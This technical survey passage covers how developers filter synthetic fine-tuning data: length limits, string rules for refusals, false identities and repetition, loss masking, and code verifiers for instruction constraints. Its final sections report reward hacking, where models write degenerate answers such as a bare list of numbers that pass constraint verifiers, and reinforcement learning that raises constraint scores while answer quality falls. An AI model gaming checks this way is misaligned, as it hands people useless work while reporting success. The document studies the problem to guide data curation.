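The filter keeps 20% + 16% + 4% = 40% of the texts, in exactly the human proportions. An exact match therefore discards a lot of data whenever the teacher rarely writes texts of a length that people favour. A developer can keep more data by trimming only the extremes and accepting a looser match.

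In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the step reduced the average length of the helpfulness conversations from 227 to 180 tokens, the same average as the human dataset that the conversations imitated. The average length of the summarisation posts fell from 488 to 402 tokens, still 13% above the human average of 356.

The length match holds only for the dataset as a whole. A set of conversations can have exactly the same mix of lengths as human data and still pair one-line answers with hard questions and long essays with easy ones.

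Other cleaning steps repaired some examples with length problems. The teacher wrote conversations one turn at a time and sometimes ran on into the other speaker's turn. Code cut the extra text at the next speaker's tag and inserted speaker tags that the teacher had left out. A length cap would have discarded a good 60-token answer followed by 300 tokens of invented dialogue, but cutting the dialogue keeps the answer. Pattern matching then removed openings such as "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post", which the teacher wrote even though the prompt forbade them. Repairs like these should come before any length test, so that the test measures the text that will go into training.

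A final filter discarded any text containing a five-word sequence that occurred in more than 5% of all generated texts, and any text that repeated the same five-word sequence more than twice. Banerjee and colleagues also checked that the remaining texts shared no common five-word sequences with the test data.

They did not test the length step on its own, but their results show that training data strongly affects the length of a model's answers. The two human helpfulness datasets they used averaged 1,052 and 400 tokens per example, and models trained on them wrote answers averaging 288 and 244 tokens. The synthetic data averaged 180 tokens per example, and models trained on it wrote answers averaging 82 tokens. These short answers won more comparisons than the longer ones at the same budget, so length alone cannot explain the advantage of the synthetic data. But a length filter also partly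 determines how much the finished model will write.

### Experiments with a minimum length

Motif Technologies' *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) compares three versions of a fine-tuning dataset that mixes human-written and synthetic examples. All three exclude sequences longer than 4,096 tokens. One has no minimum length, and the other two have minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Benchmark | No minimum | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
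|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.81 | 44.30 | 41.75 |
| MMLU Pro (harder version) | 17.97 | 18.68 | 16.32 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 34.75 | 33.34 | 32.32 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 36.86 | 35.58 | 33.45 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 59.60 | 59.49 | 50.96 |
| Math-Hard | 4.53 | 4.38 | 3.10 |
| Math500 | 15.80 | 20.40 | 9.20 |
| Published average | 30.47 | 30.88 | 24.73 |
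| Average of the seven scores | 30.47 | 30.88 | 26.73 |

The published average for the 1,024-token version looks like an error, since its seven scores average 26.73. With that correction, the loss compared with the 256-token version is 4.2 points instead of 6.2. That is still large, and scores fell on every benchmark. The biggest drops were on Math500 and on IFEval, which tests requirements such as word counts and formats. Many instructions of that kind appear in short exchanges, so removing all short exchanges would plausibly hurt IFEval scores.

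The small gain from the 256-token minimum is much less certain. Four of the seven scores fell, and the average rose only because Math500 went up by 4.6 points (23 of 500 problems). Without that benchmark, the average would have dropped from 32.9 to 32.6. Motif Technologies did not adopt this minimum. It dropped only sequences under 24 tokens from the final dataset, because it considered them unlikely to be complete exchanges.

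Motif Technologies notes that the 1,024-token minimum made the dataset substantially smaller. The experiment therefore cannot separate the harm of losing short examples from the harm of having fewer examples overall.

The same problem affects *OpenMMReasoner*, in which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images. A larger model wrote up to eight answers to each question, and they kept the roughly 583,000 whose final answer passed a rule-based check and a model judge. They then tried two further filters, one that removed extremely short answers and one that selected questions by difficulty, estimated from how often the larger model had answered correctly. The average score on three visual maths benchmarks was 55.2 with no further filter, 54.2 with the length filter and 51.3 with the difficulty filter. They used neither filter for the final dataset.

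They attribute the result to a loss of variety among the answers, but the smaller number of answers would explain it about as well. In an earlier experiment with the same questions, the average score rose from 50.5 with one answer per question to 52.7 with two, 52.9 with four and 55.2 with eight. Removing answers for any reason moves a dataset back toward the lower scores, and both filtered scores fall within this range. A fair test would compare the filtered datasets with ones from which the same number of answers had been removed at random.

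The length filter also had few bad answers left to remove. Every answer had already passed a correctness check, so most very short answers were correct.

Fang and colleagues found a large benefit from a length limit in a pipeline where nothing else checked whether problems were complete. With all filters on, their 3-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of the problems on MATH-500. Without the length limit, it solved 47.6%, the same as before training. On maths problems with tables, removing the limit lowered its score from 70.6% to 60.1%. Three-quarters of the problems in each prompt are ones the model wrote earlier, so one bad problem can lead to more like it, as in Wang and colleagues' pipeline.

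Removing the keyword filter (4.6 points) or the near-duplicate filter (3.8 points) lowered the MATH-500 score almost as much as removing the length limit, so the length limit does not stand out. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on its own majority answers, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to supervised fine-tuning.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Filtering by length relies on a correlation between length and quality, and the evidence for that correlation depends on what is compared. For hard questions, longer answers tend to be better because they contain steps that the model needs. When Huang and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering a set of difficult programming problems, its average output grew from about 2,200 to 9,400 tokens and the share of problems it solved rose from 41% to 62%. A minimum length for reasoning data can also favour questions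 that are worth reasoning about, and the OpenThoughts project selected some of its questions by the length of their answers.

Among several answers to the same question, the longer ones are more often wrong. Huang and colleagues had three models each write 10,000 answers to one programming problem. For the smallest model, the median length was 9,489 tokens for failed answers and 8,296 for successful ones. On an easier problem the gap was proportionally wider, with averages of 2,037 and 850 tokens. The token limit probably explains part of the gap, since an answer that reaches it is both very long and almost certain to fail, but models also tend to keep writing when they can't find a solution.

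Hard questions need long answers, but among answers to the same question, longer ones are more likely to be bad. A single maximum length for a whole dataset therefore removes hard questions along with bad answers, when the developer usually wants to remove only the bad answers. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this, which is a good argument for the step in Huang and colleagues' method that keeps the shortest correct answer of three. This takes more compute, because the teacher has to answer every question several times.

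Length is an even weaker guide across different teachers. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, gpt-oss-20b solved 93% with an average of 481 tokens of reasoning, while a 32-billion-parameter model that averaged 3,136 tokens solved 88%. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o condense the reasoning of several models to its main steps, less than 10% of the tokens remained for most of the models. They treat this as a rough estimate because they did not test whether a model would reach the same answer from the condensed version. A minimum length set for a wordy teacher would discard most of a concise teacher's output.

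For tasks with short answers, extra words are nearly always a fault. One of Zhao and colleagues' tasks asks for the topic of a stated fact, and the expected output for "pesticides cause pollution" is "pollution harms". They score such tasks with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the model writes "Sure! The topic word is pollution harms", its output contains both expected words, but also five others. Recall is 2/2 and precision is 2/7, so the F1 score is 0.44 instead of 1.

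A student model trained on padded outputs learns to pad, which probably explains why the length filter raised scores on Zhao and colleagues' text-writing tasks but made no difference on classification. A minimum of 256 tokens would delete every correct classification output, although it was harmless on average in Motif Technologies' mixed dataset.

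## Forbidden words, stray characters and repetition

A text of the right length can still be useless because of what it contains. The teacher may have refused the task, introduced itself by name, slipped into another language or repeated one sentence until it ran out of tokens. String rules look for such text by searching for items on a list or by counting characters and repeated passages. They are quick to write, but nearly all of them also hit some good text:

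| Unwanted text | Example | Good text that a simple rule would also drop |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings and preambles | "Sure! Here is your answer:" | a dialogue in which a shopkeeper says "Sure!" |
| Refusals | "As an AI language model, I cannot" | "As an AI researcher, she has to" |
| Requests that a text model cannot meet | "Plot these sales figures" | "Summarise the plot of Hamlet" |
| False self-descriptions | "I am Claude", in data for another company's model | a question about Claude Monet |
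| Cut-off dates | "My knowledge ends in October 2023" | "The cut-off date for applications is 1 May" |
| Leaked control markers | a marker that opens the user's turn, in the middle of an answer | a tutorial on chat formats |
| Broken encoding | "cafÃ©" for "café" | "SÃO PAULO" |
| Wrong language | a Chinese paragraph in English reasoning | a translation exercise |
| Loops | the same sentence 200 times | a song with a long refrain |
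| Tokens the student hardly saw in training | an odd username that forms a single token | a question about that user |

How the code matches words matters as much as which words are on the list. Wang and colleagues used "graph", among other words, to spot tasks unsuitable for a text model. A plain search for those five letters would drop every instruction that asks for a paragraph. Matching whole words fixes this but misses "graphs" unless the list includes the plural. Whole-word matching also still drops "Find the shortest route through this graph" when the graph is a list of connections that a text model can read.

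### Refusals, false identities and cut-off dates

Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, had ChatGPT write about 107,000 questions with answers, based on school and university courses. One filter searched for phrases such as "As an AI" and removed 1% to 2% of the examples. A second filter fetched three Wikipedia passages for each question and used a prompt to check whether they were relevant. It cut three versions of the dataset by 38% to 50%.

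A string rule that removes 1% of the data can still matter, because unwanted phrases tend to cluster on a few kinds of question. Suppose 200 of 100,000 examples ask the model who made it, and 180 of the answers name the teacher's developer. Those 180 are 0.18% of the data, but a student that fits the data closely will name the wrong developer about 90% of the time when asked who made it.

While developing its open OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI noticed that synthetic instructions mentioning a date cut-off were associated with the trained model making up cut-off dates for itself and beginning answers with "As an AI language model..." (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). It removed those instructions from the data for its 1-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but not from the earlier mix for the 7B and 13B models. The dataset shrank from 939,104 prompts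 to 866,138, but the same revision also removed maths questions on which the model's five sampled answers had no majority, so the effect of the date rule alone on size or quality is unknown.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) apply a wider rule than in the previous generation, removing examples that mention cut-off dates or other model developers in either the prompt or the answer. Other companies' models wrote most of the answers in this data, and the report describes keeping the student model's identity consistent as a meaningful amount of work. Because deleting wrong answers does not supply the right one, the training mix also includes 290 prompts about Olmo's identity.

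Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team filtered again for false identities and for prompts such as requests for a photo. This cut the data from 2,268,468 examples to 2,253,916. Nearly half of the removed examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The team had earlier sorted WildChat by topic and removed or thinned out image requests and basic greetings. It judged by hand, on its own test questions, that this earlier step improved the model's behaviour.

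Filtering on a list of developer and model names flags a lot of harmless text, because "Gemini" is also a constellation and "llama" is also an animal. Searching for a name only next to a phrase like "I am" or "trained by" is more precise, but it misses "my creators at" followed by the name.

Refusals need even more care because some of them are wanted. Three of the datasets in the Olmo 3 mix, 89,642 examples or 4% of the total, teach the model about safety and when not to comply. A refusal filter run over the whole mix would delete many of the answers those datasets are meant to provide. It makes more sense to run it only on the parts where a refusal is nearly always a failure, such as maths or Lee and colleagues' course questions.

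A rule can also limit how often a string appears instead of forbidding it. Among 57,819 general chat prompts that Ettinger and colleagues collected for reinforcement learning, the role-play character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and Monika 1,243 times. They reduced the mentions of each character to at most 10. The data still includes some role-play, but a few users' favourite characters no longer make up much of it.

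### Wrong languages, broken text and odd tokens

Ettinger and colleagues want their model to reason in English, but several of the teachers are Chinese models that sometimes switch to Chinese. They therefore drop any response in which at least 5% of the characters fall in the Unicode range for common Chinese characters.

A percentage limit can be too strict for short texts and too lenient for long ones. The answer "It is 谢谢." (Chinese for "thank you") has nine characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Two of them, or 22%, are Chinese, so a correct translation fails. A reasoning trace of 30,000 characters can include 1,400 Chinese characters, enough for several paragraphs, and pass at 4.7%. An additional limit on the longest unbroken run of Chinese would catch those paragraphs.

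The rule also tests for a script rather than a language, so it would often reject ordinary Japanese text, which uses many of the same characters, but it passes Russian or Korean text. This may be why the rule's highest published removal rate, 5.62%, is for Aya, a multilingual dataset. But Aya lost only 265 of its 98,863 examples in all, or 0.27%, so either the 5.62% figure is wrong or the team kept most of the examples that the rule flagged.

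Foreign text isn't always a defect, even for a model meant for English. When Walsh and colleagues removed all the multilingual data from a fine-tuning mix, average scores fell by about half a point, which they took as a sign that the mix was already balanced. The loss is small, and some of it may come from training on less data.

Broken encoding usually happens when software writes text in one character code and reads it in another. In UTF-8, the standard code, "é" takes two bytes, and a program that reads each byte as a separate character shows "Ã©". A rule that bans "Ã" catches this but also removes Portuguese text in capitals. Searching for the pair "Ã©" is safer, and code can often repair the text by reversing the wrong conversion. Training software won't necessarily raise an error. The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Liu and colleagues built for LLM-jp-4 can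 represent any valid UTF-8 input and applies no normalisation, so garbled text passes through unchanged.

Leaked control markers are harder to notice and can do more damage. Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens. If the teacher's answer contains the written form of one of these tokens, the student's tokenizer may convert it into the real token. An end-of-turn marker in the middle of an answer then teaches the student to stop there. Liu and colleagues' tokenizer adds the model family's name to its markers, which makes an accidental match with another model's markers unlikely. An unmatched marker stays in the data as stray text, so a filter needs to list the markers of both teacher and student.

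Some tokens, now called glitch tokens, cause trouble because they hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. Developers build the tokenizer first, often from different text than they later use to train the model, so a string can be common enough to get its own token but rare in the training text. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described the best-known case in 2023. "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, was a single token for GPT-3, and when they asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, the models gave unrelated words or evasive replies.

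Training the tokenizer on text from the model's own training corpus, as Liu and colleagues did, makes such a mismatch less likely. Their vocabulary still contains 344 tokens reserved for control markers that developers may want to add later.

A filter for glitch tokens has to run the student's tokenizer over every example, because a string that is ordinary for the teacher can be a glitch token for the student. It then flags any example containing a token on a list of rare tokens. Olmo 3's published filters include no such rule. The case for one is weaker than for control markers, since fine-tuning on a rare token also gives the model some of the training it lacked on that token.

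### Detecting repetition

To detect a loop, code can count how often each short run of tokens, called an n-gram, occurs in a text. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JT-DA*, a report on a model that reasons about tables, use runs of 10 tokens and discard a reasoning trace if the repetition count is above 20. In outline, the test is:

```
function has_loop(tokens, n = 10, limit = 20):
    counts = empty table in which every entry starts at 0
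    for i from 0 to length(tokens) - n:
        window = tokens[i] to tokens[i + n - 1]
        counts[window] = counts[window] + 1
        if counts[window] > limit:
            return true
    return false
```

To speed this up, Chi and colleagues turn each window into a number, and compute the next window's number from the last one instead of reading all 10 tokens again. With t_i as the number of token i, B as a fixed base and M as a large number that keeps the results small, this rolling hash is

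$$h_{i+1} = \left( (h_i - t_i B^{n-1}) \times B + t_{i+n} \right) \bmod M$$

With a window of three tokens and a base of 10, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give the number 314. If the next token is 1, the window becomes 1, 4, 1 and its number is (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141.

The formula in *JT-DA* does not specify whether the count refers to the most frequent window, as in the outline, or to all repeated windows together. Under the first reading, a 12-token sentence fails when it occurs for the 21st time. Under the second, a 30-token passage fails when it occurs just twice, because it already has 21 repeated windows.

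Even the lenient version drops some good text. A model working through a table of 50 rows might write the 10-word phrase "the value in the revenue column of the row for" 50 times. A row of 30 hyphens under a table heading also fails if the tokenizer treats each hyphen as a token. The test also misses loops that contain a counter. In "Step 41: check again. Step 42: check again", every window of 10 tokens includes a step number, so no two windows are the same.

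Ettinger and colleagues remove responses in which a sentence or paragraph occurs about 10 times or more, or a phrase about 50 times or more. The limit for phrases is higher because short phrases recur naturally in long reasoning. A 12-token sentence that occurs 15 times fails their rule but passes the one in the outline. They found mass repetition in about 0.1% of the responses from QwQ, a reasoning model by Alibaba. Some of these responses still reached the correct answer, so checking only the answer would have kept them.

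The published removal rates for five of their datasets show how little such rules take out:

| Dataset | Examples before filtering | Truncated or empty | Repetition | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, new part | 74,997 | 1.53% | 0.02% | 1.16% |
| OpenAssistant (chat) | 7,094 | 0.08% | none | 3.86% |
| OpenThoughts 3 (maths, code, science) | 1,200,000 | 3.22% | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
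| Precise instructions answered by QwQ | 286,003 | none | under 0.01% | 1.17% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 98,863 | 0.15% | under 0.01% | 5.62% |

The repetition rule removed fewer examples than the 0.1% repetition rate found in QwQ's responses would suggest. Many loops probably ran until the token limit, so the check for truncated reasoning removed them first. The fourth dataset shrank by more than half, to 135,851 examples, but these three rules account for less than 2%. Most of the other removed examples presumably failed the code that checked whether each answer had followed its instructions.

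Simpler measures of repetition count single words. For the code in OLMo 2's pretraining data, Walsh and colleagues discarded documents in which one word made up more than 30% of the text, or two words more than 50%, because they had found files of binary data and numbers. The same rule would delete every one-word classification output from synthetic instruction data, since one word makes up the whole text.

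Chi and colleagues also drop a reasoning trace if more than half of its tokens are on a list of filler, such as function words and vague modifiers. In "The total is the sum of the values in the column", 7 of the 11 words (64%) are function words, though the sentence contains no padding. A 50% limit is therefore reasonable only if the list leaves out most very common words.

### Dropping reasoning that says "wait"

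Some developers treat signs of hesitation as a defect. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPIN*, built a dataset of 170,000 reasoning traces about images for a robotics model. They discarded every trace with corrective words such as "wait", arguing that such words usually mean the model has based its analysis on the wrong object. They also dropped traces with phrases like "based on the provided answer", which show that the teacher knew the answer in advance.

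Their rule makes more sense for their pipeline than for most others. The teacher had the question, the correct answer and the positions of the relevant objects, and only had to write an explanation leading to the answer. If the explanation contained hesitation, it had probably gone wrong. A search for "wait" can still match good data, because a robot may have to wait for a door to open, or a chair may be in a waiting room.

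When a model has to find the answer itself, "wait" often marks the point where it notices a mistake. Dropping traces that contain the word leaves mostly questions that the model got right on the first attempt. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the model writes "wait" on 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Of every 100 traces, the rule keeps 72 easy and 8 hard, so the share of hard questions falls from 20% to 10%. The student model also gets no examples of how to correct an error.

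Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a milder filter in *ProSR* to build data for reasoning about space in images. They kept traces with at most two phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "on second thought" or "let me check", and at most three repeated sentences.

The hesitation limit can hardly have changed their data. Before filtering, traces from the three sources contained an average of 0.003 to 0.009 of these phrases. A trace needs at least three to fail, so at most 0.3% of the traces can have failed (0.009 / 3), while all the filters together discarded 49% to 61%. The phrases seem to have been rare because the prompt had already told the teacher not to keep changing its mind.

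Models trained on the filtered data scored 61.7 on average across four benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for models trained on the same number of examples without the spatial filtering. Most of that gain must come from something other than the hesitation rule. A more likely source is the rule that at least 4% of the words in a trace must be spatial terms such as "left", "behind" or "clockwise". A required-word rule like this can make errors of its own, because "He left right after the others" scores 33% without describing any position.

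### Deleting, stripping or masking

Once a rule finds an unwanted string, the developer can delete the whole example, strip out the string, or keep the text but exclude part of it from the training loss.

Deleting the whole example is the simplest option, and the only sensible one for a refusal, because nothing useful remains once the refusal is gone. Deleting an example because of a chatty opening is wasteful, since the answer that follows may be good. Banerjee and colleagues removed just the openings, while the noise filter in Zhao and colleagues' SELF-GUIDE drops the whole example.

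Stripping can damage the text if the pattern is too broad. Code that removes everything up to the first colon turns "The ratio is 3:1" into "1". Cutting a string from the middle of a text is riskier. If a filter deletes the word "wait" from the trace "The cup is to the left of the lamp. Wait, the camera is behind the table, so the cup is on the right", the two sentences contradict each other.

Masking avoids this problem. Fine-tuning code usually leaves the prompt out of the loss already, and it can leave out parts of the answer in the same way. With a mask m_j of 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

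$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_j m_j \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

If an answer has four tokens with losses of 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the average loss is 1.0. Masking the first two tokens lowers it to 0.25. The student still reads the masked tokens as context but isn't trained to write them. A developer could mask the wrong sentence about the cup and keep the correction, so the student learns to fix the error but not to make it.

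Masking is less suitable for preambles. If the mask covers "Sure! Here is your answer:", the student learns what to write after those words but gets no training in starting with the answer. Stripping the preamble provides that training because the answer then comes first in the data.

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) masks tokens according to a score instead of a string rule. The score is how much lower a better reference model's loss is on a token than the base model's. The method treats the highest-scoring tokens as informative and trains only on the top k% across the dataset. It reliably improved results in their experiments, but it requires running two models over all the data. It also masks the same share of tokens however clean the data is, whereas a string rule leaves clean text alone.

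Their theory also helps with the choice between cleaning and keeping data. For a model trained on all M tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ, they prove that

$$\text{error} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

Here η is the share of tokens that training wrongly counts or wrongly ignores. With a million tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.3 percentage points, and deleting half the data raises it only to 0.42. Reducing η from 10% to 5% lowers the first term by 5 points. By this measure, even crude deletion is worthwhile if it removes mostly bad tokens.

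But the proof assumes that tokens are drawn independently from a single distribution, which isn't true of tokens in the same text. It also doesn't account for what kind of example a rule removes. A filter that deleted every Japanese answer or every hard question would barely change the second term, even if those examples were important for training the student.

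## Checking task constraints with code

A task constraint is a requirement stated in the instruction, such as "answer in under 50 words". Each example therefore gets its own test, whereas length limits and lists of forbidden strings apply the same test to every example in a dataset. Developers call a program that checks a task constraint a verifier.

### From a requirement to a program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) established the standard way to check task constraints with code in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, uses instructions they call "verifiable", such as a request for over 400 words or for at least three mentions of a keyword. It covers 25 types of verifiable instruction in about 500 prompts, each containing one or more such instructions.

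*IndicIFEval* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to 14 Indian languages, stores each item as a prompt, a list of constraint types, and their values, such as the required word or the number of sentences. Code looks up the function for each type and calls it with the stored values. Training examples can be stored in the same format, so a few dozen functions are enough to check a very large dataset.

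Each function is short, and each can go wrong:

| Requirement | What the code does | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| at most 50 words | splits the text at spaces and counts | Japanese has no spaces, so a whole paragraph may count as one word |
| mention "AI" at least 3 times | counts matches | a search that ignores case and word boundaries finds "ai" in "rain" |
| never use the word "free" | fails the text on any match | a plain search rejects "freeze" |
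| exactly five bullet points | counts lines that start with a bullet mark | the code expects "-" and the answer uses "•" |
| valid JSON | runs a parser | a sentence before the JSON makes the parser fail |
| answer A, B, C or D | compares the output with the list, as in a label check | "(B)" doesn't match "B" |

Suppose the instruction is "Explain why leaves change colour in autumn. Use exactly three bullet points, use the word 'chlorophyll' at least twice, and stay under 40 words." In Python, the verifier could be:

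```python
import re

def verify(text):
    bullets = re.findall(r"^ *[-*] ", text, flags=re.MULTILINE)
    words = re.findall(r"\w+", text.lower())
    return (len(bullets) == 3
            and words.count("chlorophyll") >= 2
            and len(words) < 40)
```

This output passes all three tests and explains nothing:

```
- chlorophyll
- chlorophyll
- leaves
```

Strong models produce answers like this too. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same request with and without a constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. Without the constraint, it wrote a proper explanation, which three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the constraint, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the verifier but scored 2.00. Every model they compared wrote worse answers when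 the prompt included constraints, and quality dropped most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

They explain the gap with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term measures whether the response satisfies the constraints, and a verifier replaces it. The second measures how well the response fits the request, which the verifier does not check. The last term is the same for every response.

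The problem is worst when the constraint and the request conflict. If an instruction asks for a news article in two words, a pipeline that samples many answers and keeps those that pass will keep only bad ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found several IFEval items with requirements that no answer can meet, and uses a validity checker to remove contradictory combinations from its extended version of IFEval. For training data, this kind of check should come before the teacher writes any answers.

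### The constraints field in Unnatural Instructions

Constraints entered synthetic data as a prompting device. In Unnatural Instructions, the constraints field guided the teacher, and no filter used it. Honovich and colleagues tested what the field contributed. They generated data in three ways, fine-tuned T5 on 2,000 examples from each, and measured its score on held-out tasks written by people, averaged over three random seeds:

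| Use of the constraints field | Score |
|---|---|
| when writing the instruction and input, and again when writing the output | 46.9 ± 0.3 |
| only when writing the instruction and input | 43.9 ± 0.7 |
| not at all | 41.7 ± 0.2 |

The field therefore added 5.2 points, entirely through its effect on the teacher's answers. The instructions in the demonstrations already listed the allowed outputs, but Honovich and colleagues think that repeating them makes the teacher more likely to answer in the right format.

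Another of their experiments fits this account. With one of the five sets of demonstrations they tried, the teacher wrote 1,376 of 2,000 examples without any constraints, compared with 28 to 880 for the other sets. The student trained on the resulting examples scored 41.9, while the other four students scored between 46.0 and 46.9. The sets also differed in other ways, so the missing constraints may not fully explain the lower score.

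A filter could have used some of these fields, such as those that listed the allowed letters. But the fields were free text, and for most other wordings someone would have had to write a program for each constraint.

### Verifiers that a model writes

In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) have a language model write the programs. Their method, AutoIF, starts from a small set of handwritten constraints, each with a single requirement, and has the model write more. For each constraint, the model then writes several verification functions and several test cases, each pairing a sample response with the verdict it should get.

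Since the functions and the test cases can both be wrong, AutoIF checks them against each other. It keeps a function only if it runs and returns the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions return its expected verdict. If nothing is left on either side, it drops the constraint.

Take the constraint "Answer in at most five words". Suppose the model writes function A correctly, makes function B accept only fewer than five words, and has function C count characters instead of words:

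| Test case | Expected | A | B | C | Functions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is nice." | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 3 |
| "The sky is very blue." | pass | pass | fail | fail | 1 of 3 |
| "The sky is very blue here today." | fail | fail | fail | fail | 3 of 3 |
| Test cases the function gets right | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | |

The rule correctly drops C. It also drops the second test case, the only one that exposes the error in B, so B survives.

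The damage is limited in this example because a response must pass more than half of the functions. A five-word answer passes A and fails B, which is exactly half, so the pipeline wrongly rejects it, but no answer that is too long gets through. If most of the functions contained the same misreading, though, their results would override the correct function's.

AutoIF next has the model describe each function in words, and drops the constraint if a classifier labels the description as contradicting it. "Fewer than five words" doesn't contradict "at most five words", so this check would probably miss B as well.

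The remaining constraints are attached to real user questions, and the model writes several responses to each. The functions check the responses, and the model then scores from 1 to 10 how well question, constraint and response fit together. Examples that score below 8 are removed. The scoring is meant to catch clashes like the two-word news article, which the functions can't detect. With Qwen2-72B as the teacher, about 10,000 of 123,000 examples remained as fine-tuning data, and with GPT-4 about 25,000 of 210,000.

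### Verifiers in larger pipelines

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's recipe for fine-tuning Llama models, includes 29,980 examples in which GPT-4o wrote both an instruction with a verifiable constraint and the answer. The checks the paper describes for supervised fine-tuning answers removed those that were empty or mentioned models or their developers, but did not test whether answers met the constraints. Even so, removing this data, along with the synthetic maths and code data made by the same method, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6.

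To build preference pairs, the Tulu team added constraints to existing instructions, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o rate them. The team then ran verifiers on the preferred answers in a set of more than 66,000 pairs, and only about 26,000 passed. So around 60% of the answers that GPT-4o had rated best broke at least one constraint, unless many of the verifiers were wrong.

For Olmo 3, the institute applied the verifiers to the supervised data. Ettinger and colleagues took Tulu 3 instructions with added constraints, had QwQ answer them, and kept only the responses that passed the verifier for every constraint.

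*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes the same design, usually with no more than six constraints per instruction. Keeping only answers that satisfy every constraint shifts the data toward instructions with fewer constraints. If a teacher model satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, 90% of its answers to one-constraint instructions pass, compared with 53% of its answers to six-constraint instructions. A set that began with equal numbers of both would end up with 63% one-constraint examples. Generating more answers to the instructions with more constraints restores the balance.

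### Training with and without verification

The Tulu team found that adding its 26,000 verified pairs to the baseline preference data raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. Combining the verified pairs with the synthetic constraint pairs gave the best IFEval score, but the average was again slightly lower, so the team chose the unverified pairs for the final 8-billion-parameter model. The verified set was 60% smaller than the unverified set, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification had little effect or whether the loss of data hid its benefit.

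Dong and colleagues removed AutoIF's checks one at a time. They trained the student, Qwen2-7B, with supervised fine-tuning and then several rounds of preference training on its own answers, using the verification functions to pick the better ones. The two IFEval columns give the lenient score, which allows things like an extra opening line. Most constraints in the FollowBench benchmark need a model judge.

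| Data | IFEval, whole prompts | IFEval, single constraints | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| student before training | 43.6 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| all checks | 46.6 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| no check of functions against their descriptions | 45.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| no score for how well question and constraint fit | 45.2 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| no check of functions against test cases | 45.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| none of these checks | 44.4 | 54.1 | 54.0 |

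Most of the gain disappears without the checks. The differences are small, since 2.2 points on IFEval is about 12 prompts, but all three columns show the same order, so chance is a less likely explanation.

They also varied how strict the verification was. Raising the threshold for constraints left less fine-tuning data but steadily improved the student's performance, so quality mattered more than quantity here. For responses, performance peaked when a response had to pass 80% of its functions and fell when it had to pass all of them. This isn't surprising, since one faulty function is then enough to reject a good response.

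The choice of teacher model had a larger effect than any of the checks. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the student's score on whole prompts rose by 0.9 points with data from Qwen2-72B and by 9.3 points with data from GPT-4, though GPT-4's dataset was also 2.5 times larger.

Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 examples of verified constraint data to a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. The IFEval score rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 35.4 to 25.0. They did not train on an unverified version, and Tulu 3 had a large gain from unverified data, so most of the IFEval gain may come from training on examples with constraints rather than from verifying them.

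*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) suggests that removing examples can hurt a model's ability to follow constraints. Its data-selection methods, which don't check constraints, improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best results on IFEval.

Verifiers can do more harm as a reward in reinforcement learning than as a filter. Yoon and colleagues trained five model setups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with verifiers as the reward. The average share of prompts with all constraints satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93% on IFBench, a benchmark of harder constraints, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts where a model failed the constraints before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points.

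A filter only selects from what the teacher writes, so if 2% of the answers that pass are empty, 2% of the data is empty. But reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing the verifiers can make empty answers more common with every update. A teacher trained this way will write more of them, and a filter that uses the same verifiers will keep them. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but answered less well than the version before it.

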